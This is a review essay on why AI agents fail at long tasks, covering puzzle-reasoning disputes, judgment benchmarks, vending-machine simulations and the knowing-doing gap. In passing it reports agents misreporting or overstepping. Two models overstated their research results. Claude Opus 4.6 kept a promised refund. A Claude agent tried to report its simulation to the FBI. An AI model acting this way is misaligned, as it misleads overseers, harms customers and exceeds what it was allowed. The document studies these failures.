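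Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The thinking models' success rates dropped steeply starting at seven or eight disks and reached zero with a few more. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, although they were well below their length limit.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models no longer had to find a method. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers take this as evidence of a limit in how models follow logical steps.

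One objection to that result is that the models probably knew the algorithm already, since the Towers of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a reminder wouldn't help a model whose problem was accuracy. The Apple group answered this objection by repeating the test with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again the algorithm made no difference. But the finding that seems worst for the models' reasoning is also good evidence for the rival view, because a model that fails with a complete method in front of it has failed at execution, by Sinha and colleagues' definition.

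Even the sudden collapse may be partly an effect of compounding errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time, which is what a constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce over 255 moves. At that accuracy, it would solve seven disks 43% of the time, nine disks 3% and ten disks about 0.1%. Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success, so the success rate can drop sharply even if the model remains just as accurate on each move.

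The Apple group reran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in its word choice, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but not other errors, since a model that always picks the most likely word can still make a wrong move.

Another result in the paper is harder to explain by compounding errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are exactly the ten-disk solution. A model that followed the algorithm with a small, constant risk of error should have lasted equally long on both, so something about the larger puzzle made Claude worse at the same moves.

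The model may have taken shortcuts because it expected a very long answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, makes a similar suggestion. Lawsen first argued that models ran out of space at about seven disks, but readers pointed out that this assumed the models wrote out the whole list of moves repeatedly. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about twelve disks, so the models failed well before they reached the limit. Lawsen then argued that models misjudge how much room they have and stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

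Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They almost always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. This shows that they knew the algorithm, but not that they could have followed it, because a program that appears in many textbooks is easy to retrieve.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the problem of long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't have been the whole cause. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution, which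 looks more like a lack of direction than a series of slips.

### Crossing the river

Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, included cases that are impossible to solve. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but Apple had counted the models' failures on those cases against them.

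Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles from a revised version of their paper. They defended the rest because models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four crossings, yet it could make 100 correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how difficult a puzzle is for a model. They suggest that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rarer on the web, which would fit the retrieval view.

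Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger boat allows many solutions, so a model can repeat a simple routine. The smaller one allows very few, so the model has to search for one. Difficulty with that search is closer to a planning problem than an execution problem, and it is probably the best evidence for missing reasoning that the dispute has produced.

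In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) of Pfizer object to testing models without tools. They accept that the models' performance collapsed but attribute this to an agentic gap. In their view, Apple's test had shown "an otherwise capable mind lacking the tools for action". They tested o4-mini and GPT-4o with tools and describe behavior ranging from simply carrying out a procedure to noticing and correcting a bad approach.

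The Apple group answers by comparing the models to a student in a mathematics exam. Software could do the integration instantly, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands it. Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Excluding tools makes sense when testing what a model can do alone, but a test of why agents fail should include them, since they are part of the agent. Tools can take over only some kinds of work, though. An agent can use a program to solve the Towers of Hanoi, but it has to follow a ten-page refund policy itself when dealing with an angry customer.

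### Sotala's sliding puzzle

Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, starts from tasks that seem too easy to fail, whereas the arguments so far depend on making a task harder until the model fails.

One task was a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid with six named pieces, such as Sun, Leaf and Snake, and three empty squares. The models had to find the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode on, reported checking its solution several times, yet pieces vanished from its board and reappeared. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all made an illegal diagonal move at some point. GPT-4.5 also declared its 30-move solution the shortest possible.

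The shortest solution takes 15 moves. One of Sotala's readers noticed that each piece must travel at least its horizontal distance plus its vertical distance. For the six pieces, those distances add up to 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15, so no solution can be shorter.

Sotala argues that models trained on so much text, including many puzzles and a great deal of logic, should be able to solve such puzzles if their training carried over to new problems. They could certainly learn to do so from a few examples, but their need for those examples suggests to Sotala that they lack a general ability to see what a problem requires, which any system would need to handle truly new situations. Sotala adds that a later model's success on these tasks would prove nothing.

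Other failures in the post are similar. Claude was helping to write a story in which federal agents with police powers had to investigate a haunted hospital, and it proposed that they pose as health inspectors. When Sotala pointed out that they could use their own authority, Claude agreed at once. When asked to write a very young child, it gave the character the thoughts of someone older, but it easily rewrote the passage when Sotala asked for thoughts that fit the child's age. Sotala's explanation is that the model follows a familiar pattern before considering whether it fits.

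When Sotala first described a sliding puzzle in general terms and asked how to solve it, Claude named a suitable search algorithm. Given the actual grid in the next message, it wrote the algorithm as a program, ran it and found the 15-move solution.

So the model had the knowledge and could apply it, but only after a question cued the method. van Duijn and colleagues discuss a similar gap in how models handle other people's beliefs, and list three possible causes. The ability may be missing, the model may have it but not use it unprompted, or the relevant knowledge may have no connection to how the model chooses actions. Claude's success after a general question rules out the first explanation for this puzzle and fits the second. Sotala could still call the failure a lack of reasoning, since recognizing the type of problem is arguably part of reasoning, but it is a smaller gap than an inability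 to generalize.

Readers also questioned whether the puzzle is as easy as it looks. One tried to solve it using only written text and repeatedly lost track of the pieces before reaching 15 moves. A child with a real board doesn't have to remember where the pieces are. Others noted that people are bad at transferring what they learn, and that students often fail to recognize a puzzle they have just solved when its names and appearance change.

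Some readers got better results from models that Sotala had not tried on the puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved it by writing a search program without a hint, and o4-mini gave the right number on its first attempt. In the discussion, Sotala began listing ways a thinking model could catch such mistakes, such as checking a story for contradictions with earlier passages. Sotala also edited the post, lowering the stated chance that thinking models would leave the overall picture unchanged from 70% to at most 30%.

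The argument also infers too much from surprising failures. People are surprised when a model fails at a task they find easy, which shows that a model's abilities are distributed differently from a person's. This alone does not show that the model lacks a single general ability, because it could have that ability and still be poor at keeping track of a grid in text.

### Ruthenis on staying on target

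Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, applies the idea of familiar patterns to agents. Sotala quotes Ruthenis's account, in which models solve a problem by finding the closest template in memory and filling in the details. People can also start from a template, but they can reshape it until it fits the problem. Ruthenis compares the human method to coloring in an irregular outline with a pencil, and the models' method to covering the outline with ready-made paper shapes. With enough shapes the result can come close, but each complicated outline needs many more of them.

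Ruthenis takes agency to mean staying on target over long chains of inference. When an agent starts writing a large program, the program resembles thousands of others. After weeks of work and hundreds of decisions, it has a structure of its own, and the next decision depends on details that no template contains. Ruthenis argues that newer models get further because they have more templates, but that they are no better at continuing once no template fits.

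Ruthenis's account of failure on long tasks differs from the view that small errors compound. If errors compound, a long, repetitive task is risky because it has many steps. On Ruthenis's account, such a task should be fairly safe, and the risk grows as the work moves away from anything familiar. The River Crossing results fit Ruthenis's account better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could ferry 100 pairs but struggled with five. The running-sum experiment fits the compounding account, because the task stays equally familiar as the models keep adding.

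Ruthenis wrote the essay in early 2025, made predictions that others could check, and expected other views of AI progress to lose their credibility by the end of that year. The predictions looked good for a while. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, there was a period of doubt in 2025 about whether human-level AI would arrive soon. But in early 2026, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

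Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Corrêa and colleagues' comparison has no score for GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning problems and GPT-5 solved 205, which is hard to describe as a subtle improvement. However, Ruthenis was mainly writing about making models larger, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute much of GPT-5's gain to training for reasoning.

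Ruthenis also expected reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth was well placed to know whether the solution was new. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. The computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

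Ruthenis wrote that longer reasoning would probably not lead to mathematics being solved, but that if it did, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold. Mathematics is not solved, and famous problems such as P versus NP remain open. But events have come close enough to that outcome to weaken the forecasts that depend on it not happening.

People more optimistic than Ruthenis also underestimated AI progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's mid-January forecast for the length of software tasks that models could complete already looked too low by early March. Another forecast, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, was first judged wrong, but the case looked more ambiguous on closer inspection.

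Later evidence also counts against the doubts about software agents, though not conclusively. Ruthenis wrote that agents break down once a program becomes complex enough. According to METR's report by Kinniment and colleagues, by November 2026 public models could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But those tasks had checkable answers, and Ruthenis had already objected that METR's earlier tasks were tidier than real work. It is too early to judge the main long-term prediction, that language models will still be tools in the 2030s and that general intelligence will need a different approach.

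### Unfamiliar games and new theorems

Testing whether models can handle novelty requires tasks that nobody has taught them. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. The foundation reported that, at launch, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%. At the time, this result was among the strongest evidence for Sotala and Ruthenis's view.

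That support lasted about eight months. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In another post that month, he reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Some of the gain could come from practice on similar games, since developers knew what kind of test to prepare for once the games were public. The gain therefore doesn't prove that the models now handle every kind of novelty. But a player still has to discover the rules of each new game, and a collection of templates good enough to do that is hard to distinguish from an ability to generalize.

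GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points from a change in the software around it. If the model had lacked the reasoning required for the games it failed on the standard setup, the new setup could have helped only by supplying some of that reasoning. This favors Khan and colleagues' idea of an agentic gap, at least for those games.

The mathematical results are stronger evidence against pure retrieval. Claude could not have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no text contained one. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Claude evidently followed a chain of inference far longer than any sliding puzzle requires.

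But it did so under favorable conditions. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Lean also rejects a wrong line in a proof, so a model can try again before the mistake spreads. An agent designing a product or negotiating a contract gets no such signal. The proof therefore refutes the claim that models can only rearrange familiar solutions, but not the narrower claim that they go astray when they get no feedback on their mistakes.

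The evidence is also compatible with Sotala's observation that models fail to use abilities they have. *Humanity's First Exam* provides recent support, since the best models' scores dropped when they had to answer several versions of an easy question consistently. Ruthenis had described a model's competence as scattered points, where it can do one task and fail at another that any person would find equally easy. A model can have such gaps and still reason excellently elsewhere, so they no longer support the conclusion that reasoning as such is missing.

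The surviving part of Ruthenis's argument is mostly a claim about training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, code and games, and Ruthenis predicted that the gains would not carry over to work that is hard to check. Almost all the successes that count against the view come from fields where answers are easy to check. Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence against even this narrower claim, but progress on those tasks is also the hardest to measure.

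## The view that judgment, memory and learning are what is missing

People who hold a third view accept that current models can make plans and carry out long ones. They think agents fall short because they are poor at judging which efforts deserve more work and don't get better at a job by doing it. Tests in mathematics and programming mostly hide both weaknesses, because a program can quickly reject a bad answer and each problem is independent of the others.

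Much of the recent speed-up in AI progress has come in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found signs of faster improvement on three measures, which mostly cover those two fields. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is harder to check.

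### Persistence and discernment

A few lines of code in the harness can make an agent persistent by prompting the model to try again whenever it stops short of the goal. Ideas are easy to get too, because a model asked for 20 approaches will write 20. Some people therefore argue that the scarce ability is discernment, the part of judgment used to tell which attempts deserve more effort and which to abandon. Without it, persistence can make matters worse, as when a stuck agent keeps trying variations that are less and less likely to work.

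An agent needs better judgment when each failed attempt takes longer. Suppose each new approach to a problem has a 2% chance of being good. The chance of finding at least one good approach in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>, which is almost 100% for 1,000 attempts but only 18% for ten. An agent writing a computer-checked proof can make 1,000 attempts, and the checker will show which one works. An agent with six weeks to find out why a travel website is losing customers may have time for only ten, and several of those could produce a plausible report that is wrong, so it has to pick a good approach before it sees any results.

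People seem to acquire discernment slowly. At first they analyze each case with effort, and after enough cases they can quickly recognize a project in trouble. An agent can imitate the first stage if its harness makes it compare many options at length. Google's AI co-scientist, for example, generates scientific hypotheses and ranks them in simulated debates. But the model's own quick judgment does not improve however many debates it runs, so its lack of discernment is connected to its lack of learning.

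### Learning on the job

A company normally stops adjusting a model's parameters when it releases the model. After that, the model can use new information only while that information is in its context. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements through experience after the initial training.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), a widely read essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for the importance of learning from experience. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get models to do simple jobs such as editing transcripts. Their work was passable, but feedback didn't improve it over the following months the way it would have improved a human editor's. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has never touched the instrument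 and won't learn to play this way however good the advice becomes.

Learning on the job hardly matters for a single flight booking, but it does for an agent that arranges a company's travel for six weeks. By the third week, a human assistant would know that one manager says "cheap" but complains about every early departure, and that the finance office rejects receipts from a certain hotel. The assistant would also be faster and no longer make the errors of the first few days. An agent starts its hundredth booking with the same parameters it had for the first, plus whatever notes its harness has kept.

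Some researchers at AI companies expected this limitation to end soon. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying solution to continual learning would probably arrive in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, suggested that models may get most of the benefit without changing their parameters, if they become better at learning from text in their context and the context becomes long enough to hold months of work. Patel thought an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person was more likely to arrive around 2032.

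Another proposal is for AI systems to train themselves. Reinforcement learning can already teach a model almost any narrow skill for which someone has built practice tasks and a way to score them. If a model could build these for whatever job it was given, it could turn its experience into new skills without a person's help. But to score its own practice, the model would have to know what good work in that job looks like, so poor judgment would limit this kind of learning too.

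### METR's judgment tasks

METR tried to measure judgment directly in November 2026. The update by Kinniment and colleagues mainly reports results on tasks with checkable answers, but it also covers open-ended work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. A model can't solve either task by trying answers until a program accepts one.

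On the philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. Reports differ on the evaluation designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that none was good enough for METR to use, which is a milder verdict because an unusable design can still contain a useful idea. Both also report that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal's version fits the Opus 5.5 rating better.

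So models were improving quickly at this task but had not yet produced work that METR wanted. A designer inside METR knows which evaluations the organization has already tried and what it needs next, so some of the models' weakness may come from missing background that a longer briefing could supply. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". There were too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve.

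Data from ordinary office work suggest the same thing. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Faisal reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, based on figures published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam calculated that models complete employees' real tasks 80% of the time when the tasks would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths of roughly five and eleven hours, respectively, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

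Poor judgment is only one possible explanation for a gap that large. Employees often give vague instructions and leave out facts that every colleague knows. They may also send their easiest tasks to other software, or reject work that an automatic test would have passed. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join the University of California, Berkeley, was unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

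### Agents as researchers

Scientific research requires a lot of judgment, because a researcher may work for months before learning whether an idea was any good. Research also lets outsiders compare an agent's choices with those of experts.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not have read the answers during training. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the results and rejected both.

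This is close to what the third view predicts, that agents would do the work competently but produce research that experts would not accept. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approach to the same problem, and might have been hard to persuade that a different one was sound. A fairer comparison would have mixed the agents' work with work by people new to the problem and not told the reviewers which was which.

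Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) used a more objective measure. Human researchers had recently found a better way to train models, and Epoch AI asked two models that had not seen it to invent a method that worked as well. Each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Claude Fable 5's to 50.2.

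These models got numerical feedback from every experiment, but they could run only a limited number, so they had to guess which ideas were worth testing. The study is therefore good evidence about discernment when attempts are limited, though it also tests the ability to invent good ideas, which is different from recognizing them. Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but still did not fully solve the task. Since they knew the main idea, something else must have caused their remaining shortfall, perhaps how they put the method into practice.

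Both original models also overstated their results in their write-ups. For an agent that works alone for weeks, this could do more damage than the weak results, because an agent that mistakes a 2% gain for a success will build on it instead of trying something else. The overstatement could come from poor judgment or from training that rewards reports people like to read, and the write-ups alone don't show which.

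*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a model's judgment without requiring it to invent or execute anything. The model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and its choice is compared with that of human experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Small differences of this kind grow when an agent has to choose among many options. Suppose it puts eight proposals, one of which is the best, through a three-round knockout tournament. If it makes the right choice in 77% of comparisons, the best proposal wins 46% of the time (0.77<sup>3</sup>). At 60% accuracy, the best proposal wins 22% of the time, and picking at random would give 12.5%.

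With so few pairs, even the 60% is uncertain. Random guessing would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance. The third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance at ranking research proposals as experts do, even though it could learn the unfamiliar games of *ARC-AGI-3*.

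The expert labels are judgments, however, and can be wrong. If people agree with them only about three quarters of the time, many of the pairs must be close or a matter of preference. A stronger test would be to have researchers carry out the proposals and then check who had predicted the better ones.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI is substantially speeding up the company's progress, which complicates the view that poor judgment keeps agents from doing useful research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on research and development, and observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding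 up further.

Readers can't check much of the basis for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers the whole company, where people still choose many of the research directions. A laboratory could double its pace by giving the engineering to agents and leaving the judgment to its staff. Judgment would then limit companies less than it limits agents working alone, at least until agents tested ideas faster than the staff could evaluate them.

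### Running a shop

Running a vending machine doesn't require expert knowledge, unlike writing a research proposal. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models a simulated machine and $500, and charged them a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but a full run could take more than 20 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. The harness therefore showed it only the most recent part of the history and supplied a notepad and searchable storage for the rest.

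Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had some runs that collapsed. In a typical case, the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, failed to restock the machine and then misread the situation further. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the simulation still charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

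Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a run collapsed and when the context filled up, so forgetting does not seem to have been the main cause. The agents often had the correct delivery date in their context, but they lacked the judgment to wait a day and check before concluding that something had gone badly wrong.

A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers that overcharge or fail to deliver. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500, and three months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, though no person has played a full year to confirm it. Both models are now several releases old.

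The bank balance is also an incomplete measure of judgment. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. This raises the score in a simulation, but a real shop would eventually lose customers over it.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, an experiment described in *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025). Claude sold some items at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to the staff discount, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A human shopkeeper might make the same mistake once, but few would agree with the objection and then return to the old practice the same week.

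### Whether judgment is a kind of reasoning

Someone who thinks agents are limited by missing reasoning could argue that all of this evidence supports their view. Deciding whether a research proposal is promising means thinking through what would happen if someone carried it out. On this account, judgment is just reasoning about questions whose answers are slow or hard to check, and it will improve as reasoning does.

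METR's philosophical arguments support this account to some extent. Evaluating an argument means finding unstated assumptions and checking whether the conclusion follows, which is reasoning in the ordinary sense and requires no experience of a particular workplace or results from past experiments. If models are worse than people at this, their reasoning has a weakness that computer-checked proofs do not reveal. The progress on evaluation design also fits this account, since models that design better evaluations generally reason better.

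The *TASTE* rerun suggests the opposite. Newer models reason much better by almost every other measure, but the three that Wang tested did no better than the earlier ones. Experts also often know that a project will fail before they can explain why, because it resembles others they have seen fail. This knowledge depends on having seen the outcomes of many projects. Published research contains relatively little of it, because people write up their successes more often than the ideas they quickly dropped.

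How companies train models may explain both results. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models may be worse at judgment because they have had less practice at it with reliable feedback. This could be true whether or not judgment draws on the same ability as proof. If it is right, developers could improve models' judgment with better records of expert decisions and their outcomes, without a new kind of model, though in many fields the outcomes take years to arrive.

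For someone using an agent, whether extra thinking improves judgment matters more than whether judgment is classified as reasoning. If judgment is mostly reasoning, a model should choose better research proposals when it has more time to analyze them. But if judgment depends on experience the model has never had, more analysis will mostly produce longer justifications for the same choices.

### Whether notes can stand in for learning

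Most harnesses for long jobs already have some form of memory. The agent writes notes to a file or database, and the harness later puts the relevant ones back into the agent's context. This works well for facts. Once an agent has noted that the finance office rejects a certain hotel's receipts, it can avoid booking that hotel again. It can also share the note immediately with a thousand other agents, which is faster than any human employee can pass on experience.

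Notes work less well for skills, as Patel's saxophone example shows. A written description of good editing leaves out most of what a good editor does. But the comparison may be too pessimistic about models, because they can learn much more from written examples than a person can. A model might learn more from 200 of an editor's past corrections than from any set of rules, provided it can use that much text well.

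Memory can also preserve mistakes. If an agent misunderstands a program and saves that misunderstanding, it will begin every later session with the same error, and some programmers turn memory off for this reason. Serval's altered counter, which the model never corrected, is a small example. An agent that has lost the original context has only the note, without the other memories that often help a person sense that an entry looks wrong.

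Better records may have helped in the second phase of Anthropic's shop. Anthropic gave newer Claude models a customer database and better tools for tracking stock, and required them to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. In most weeks, the shop no longer lost money. Because the models, tools and rules all changed, it is unclear how much the records contributed. Anthropic gave much of the credit to the compulsory procedures, which made the agent look up information when it needed it.

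An agent with perfect notes would still have to recognize when one applied. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had usually received evidence of their original error but carried on anyway. Claude's discount codes are a similar case, because Claude itself had stated the right policy only days before.

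## Whether models act on what they know

When Claude returned to the discount codes it had just abolished, it showed the knowing-doing gap, the difference between stating the right action and taking it. If such gaps are common, better reasoning alone may not help agents much. For example, a better way to compare fares wouldn't help a booking agent that correctly works out that the 9:15 flight is cheapest and then books the 7:40.

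Such a failure would seem to favor the execution view, since the agent had the right answer. But someone who thinks agents lack reasoning could reply that the agent never understood the comparison and only imitated the usual form of fare comparisons. On the third view, an agent can know every relevant fact and still judge badly what to do.

An agent fails to act on what it knows only when it reaches the right conclusion and then does something else. An agent may instead know each fare and baggage rule without having worked out which flight to book. Studies of the gap between knowing and acting often count both cases.

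### Games and buttons

The idea entered research on language models through games. In 2024, *BALROG* (Paglieri and colleagues) and *LMAct* (Ruoss and colleagues) tested models on games such as grid worlds and tic-tac-toe. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that both found that models could describe a task or the consequences of their moves but still played badly. In tic-tac-toe, the leading models of the time barely beat an opponent that moved at random.

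The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term more narrowly, to refer to a model that can write a correct algorithm but cannot carry it out. A model can get around this by having an ordinary program run the algorithm, which is how Claude eventually solved Sotala's sliding puzzle.

It is hard to score what a model knows about a whole game, so Schmied and colleagues chose a task with a known formula for the right action. The task is called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The model is in a room with several colored buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to choose between pressing the best button so far and trying others that might be better.

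A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It gives each button a score, which is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks with use. In the simple version that Schmied and colleagues use in their training examples, a button with average payout *m* after *n* presses scores

$$U = m + \sqrt{1/n}.$$

The player always presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has an unlimited bonus, so it comes before any button the player has tried. With three buttons, the scores might be:

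| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Green | 0 | none yet | unlimited | unlimited |

The rule picks green. If green then gives a reward of 0.2, its score becomes 1.2 and the rule picks blue next. It does this even though red has the best average, because a single press gives little information about blue's usual reward.

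The experimenters asked Gemma2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted a computation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. By that standard, 89% of the computations were correct. They called a press optimal if it went to the button with the highest score, and greedy if it went to the highest-scoring button among those the model had already tried. The version that Schmied and colleagues published in 2026 divides all the model's presses as follows:

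| Computation | Greedy | Optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

(The top row adds up to 90%, slightly more than the 89% in the first version's appendix and the 87% in the main text of both versions.) When the computation was correct, the model made the optimal press only 24% of the time and a greedy one 64%. The computation had some influence, since the model made the optimal press only 6% of the time when the computation was wrong.

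This gap is large, but it is mostly one kind of failure. By definition, a greedy press can differ from the optimal one only if the optimal button is untried. So in nearly two thirds of these cases, the model's own working pointed to a new button and it pressed a familiar one. A model that stops exploring early will repeat this error on every later press, so the 58% overstates the number of separate errors. In a related test with ten buttons, Gemma2 27B tried only about 65% of them and had mostly stopped trying new ones after ten presses.

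When the experimenters made the model try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB rule. So it could act on what it knew about buttons it had already tried, and its main weakness was that it tended not to try new ones.

Reluctance to explore is not always a mistake. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained to imitate the UCB rule learned to beat it by exploring less. The larger Gemma2 models also beat the rule in Schmied and colleagues' test with 20 buttons, which the researchers attribute to the limit of 50 presses. A model that breaks the rule after being told to follow it has still failed, but that failure is different from choosing badly.

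### Training on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models toward reasoning and actions that earned more reward. After training, the smallest Gemma2 model, with 2 billion parameters, tried more of the ten buttons, an increase of 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe, training raised the small model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

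These gains depended on written reasoning. When the experimenters trained the small model to answer without it, the model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned first.

The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the split between computations and actions in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Still, most of the gap in this task came from a failure to explore, and the trained models explored more.

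Later work sometimes assumes the gap without measuring it. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that answer questions about scientific papers. A model may correctly identify the section likely to contain the answer and then repeat a search that has already failed. The researchers attribute this to the knowing-doing gap, but the model might not know how to search that section.

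### Knowing only when asked

A gap of this kind also appears without any buttons or tools. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) collects science questions with fatal flaws. In one, a set of card decks has 543 clubs, but Jake holds 561 of them and then puts back 111. When asked how many clubs are in the deck, GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93, but it recognized that the numbers were impossible when asked whether the question had a problem.

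Across 1,000 such questions, GPT-4 pointed out the flaw 34.9% of the time when simply asked for an answer, 48.6% when the prompt mentioned that there might be a problem, and 88.1% when asked directly whether there was one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B went from 10.8% to 95.0%.

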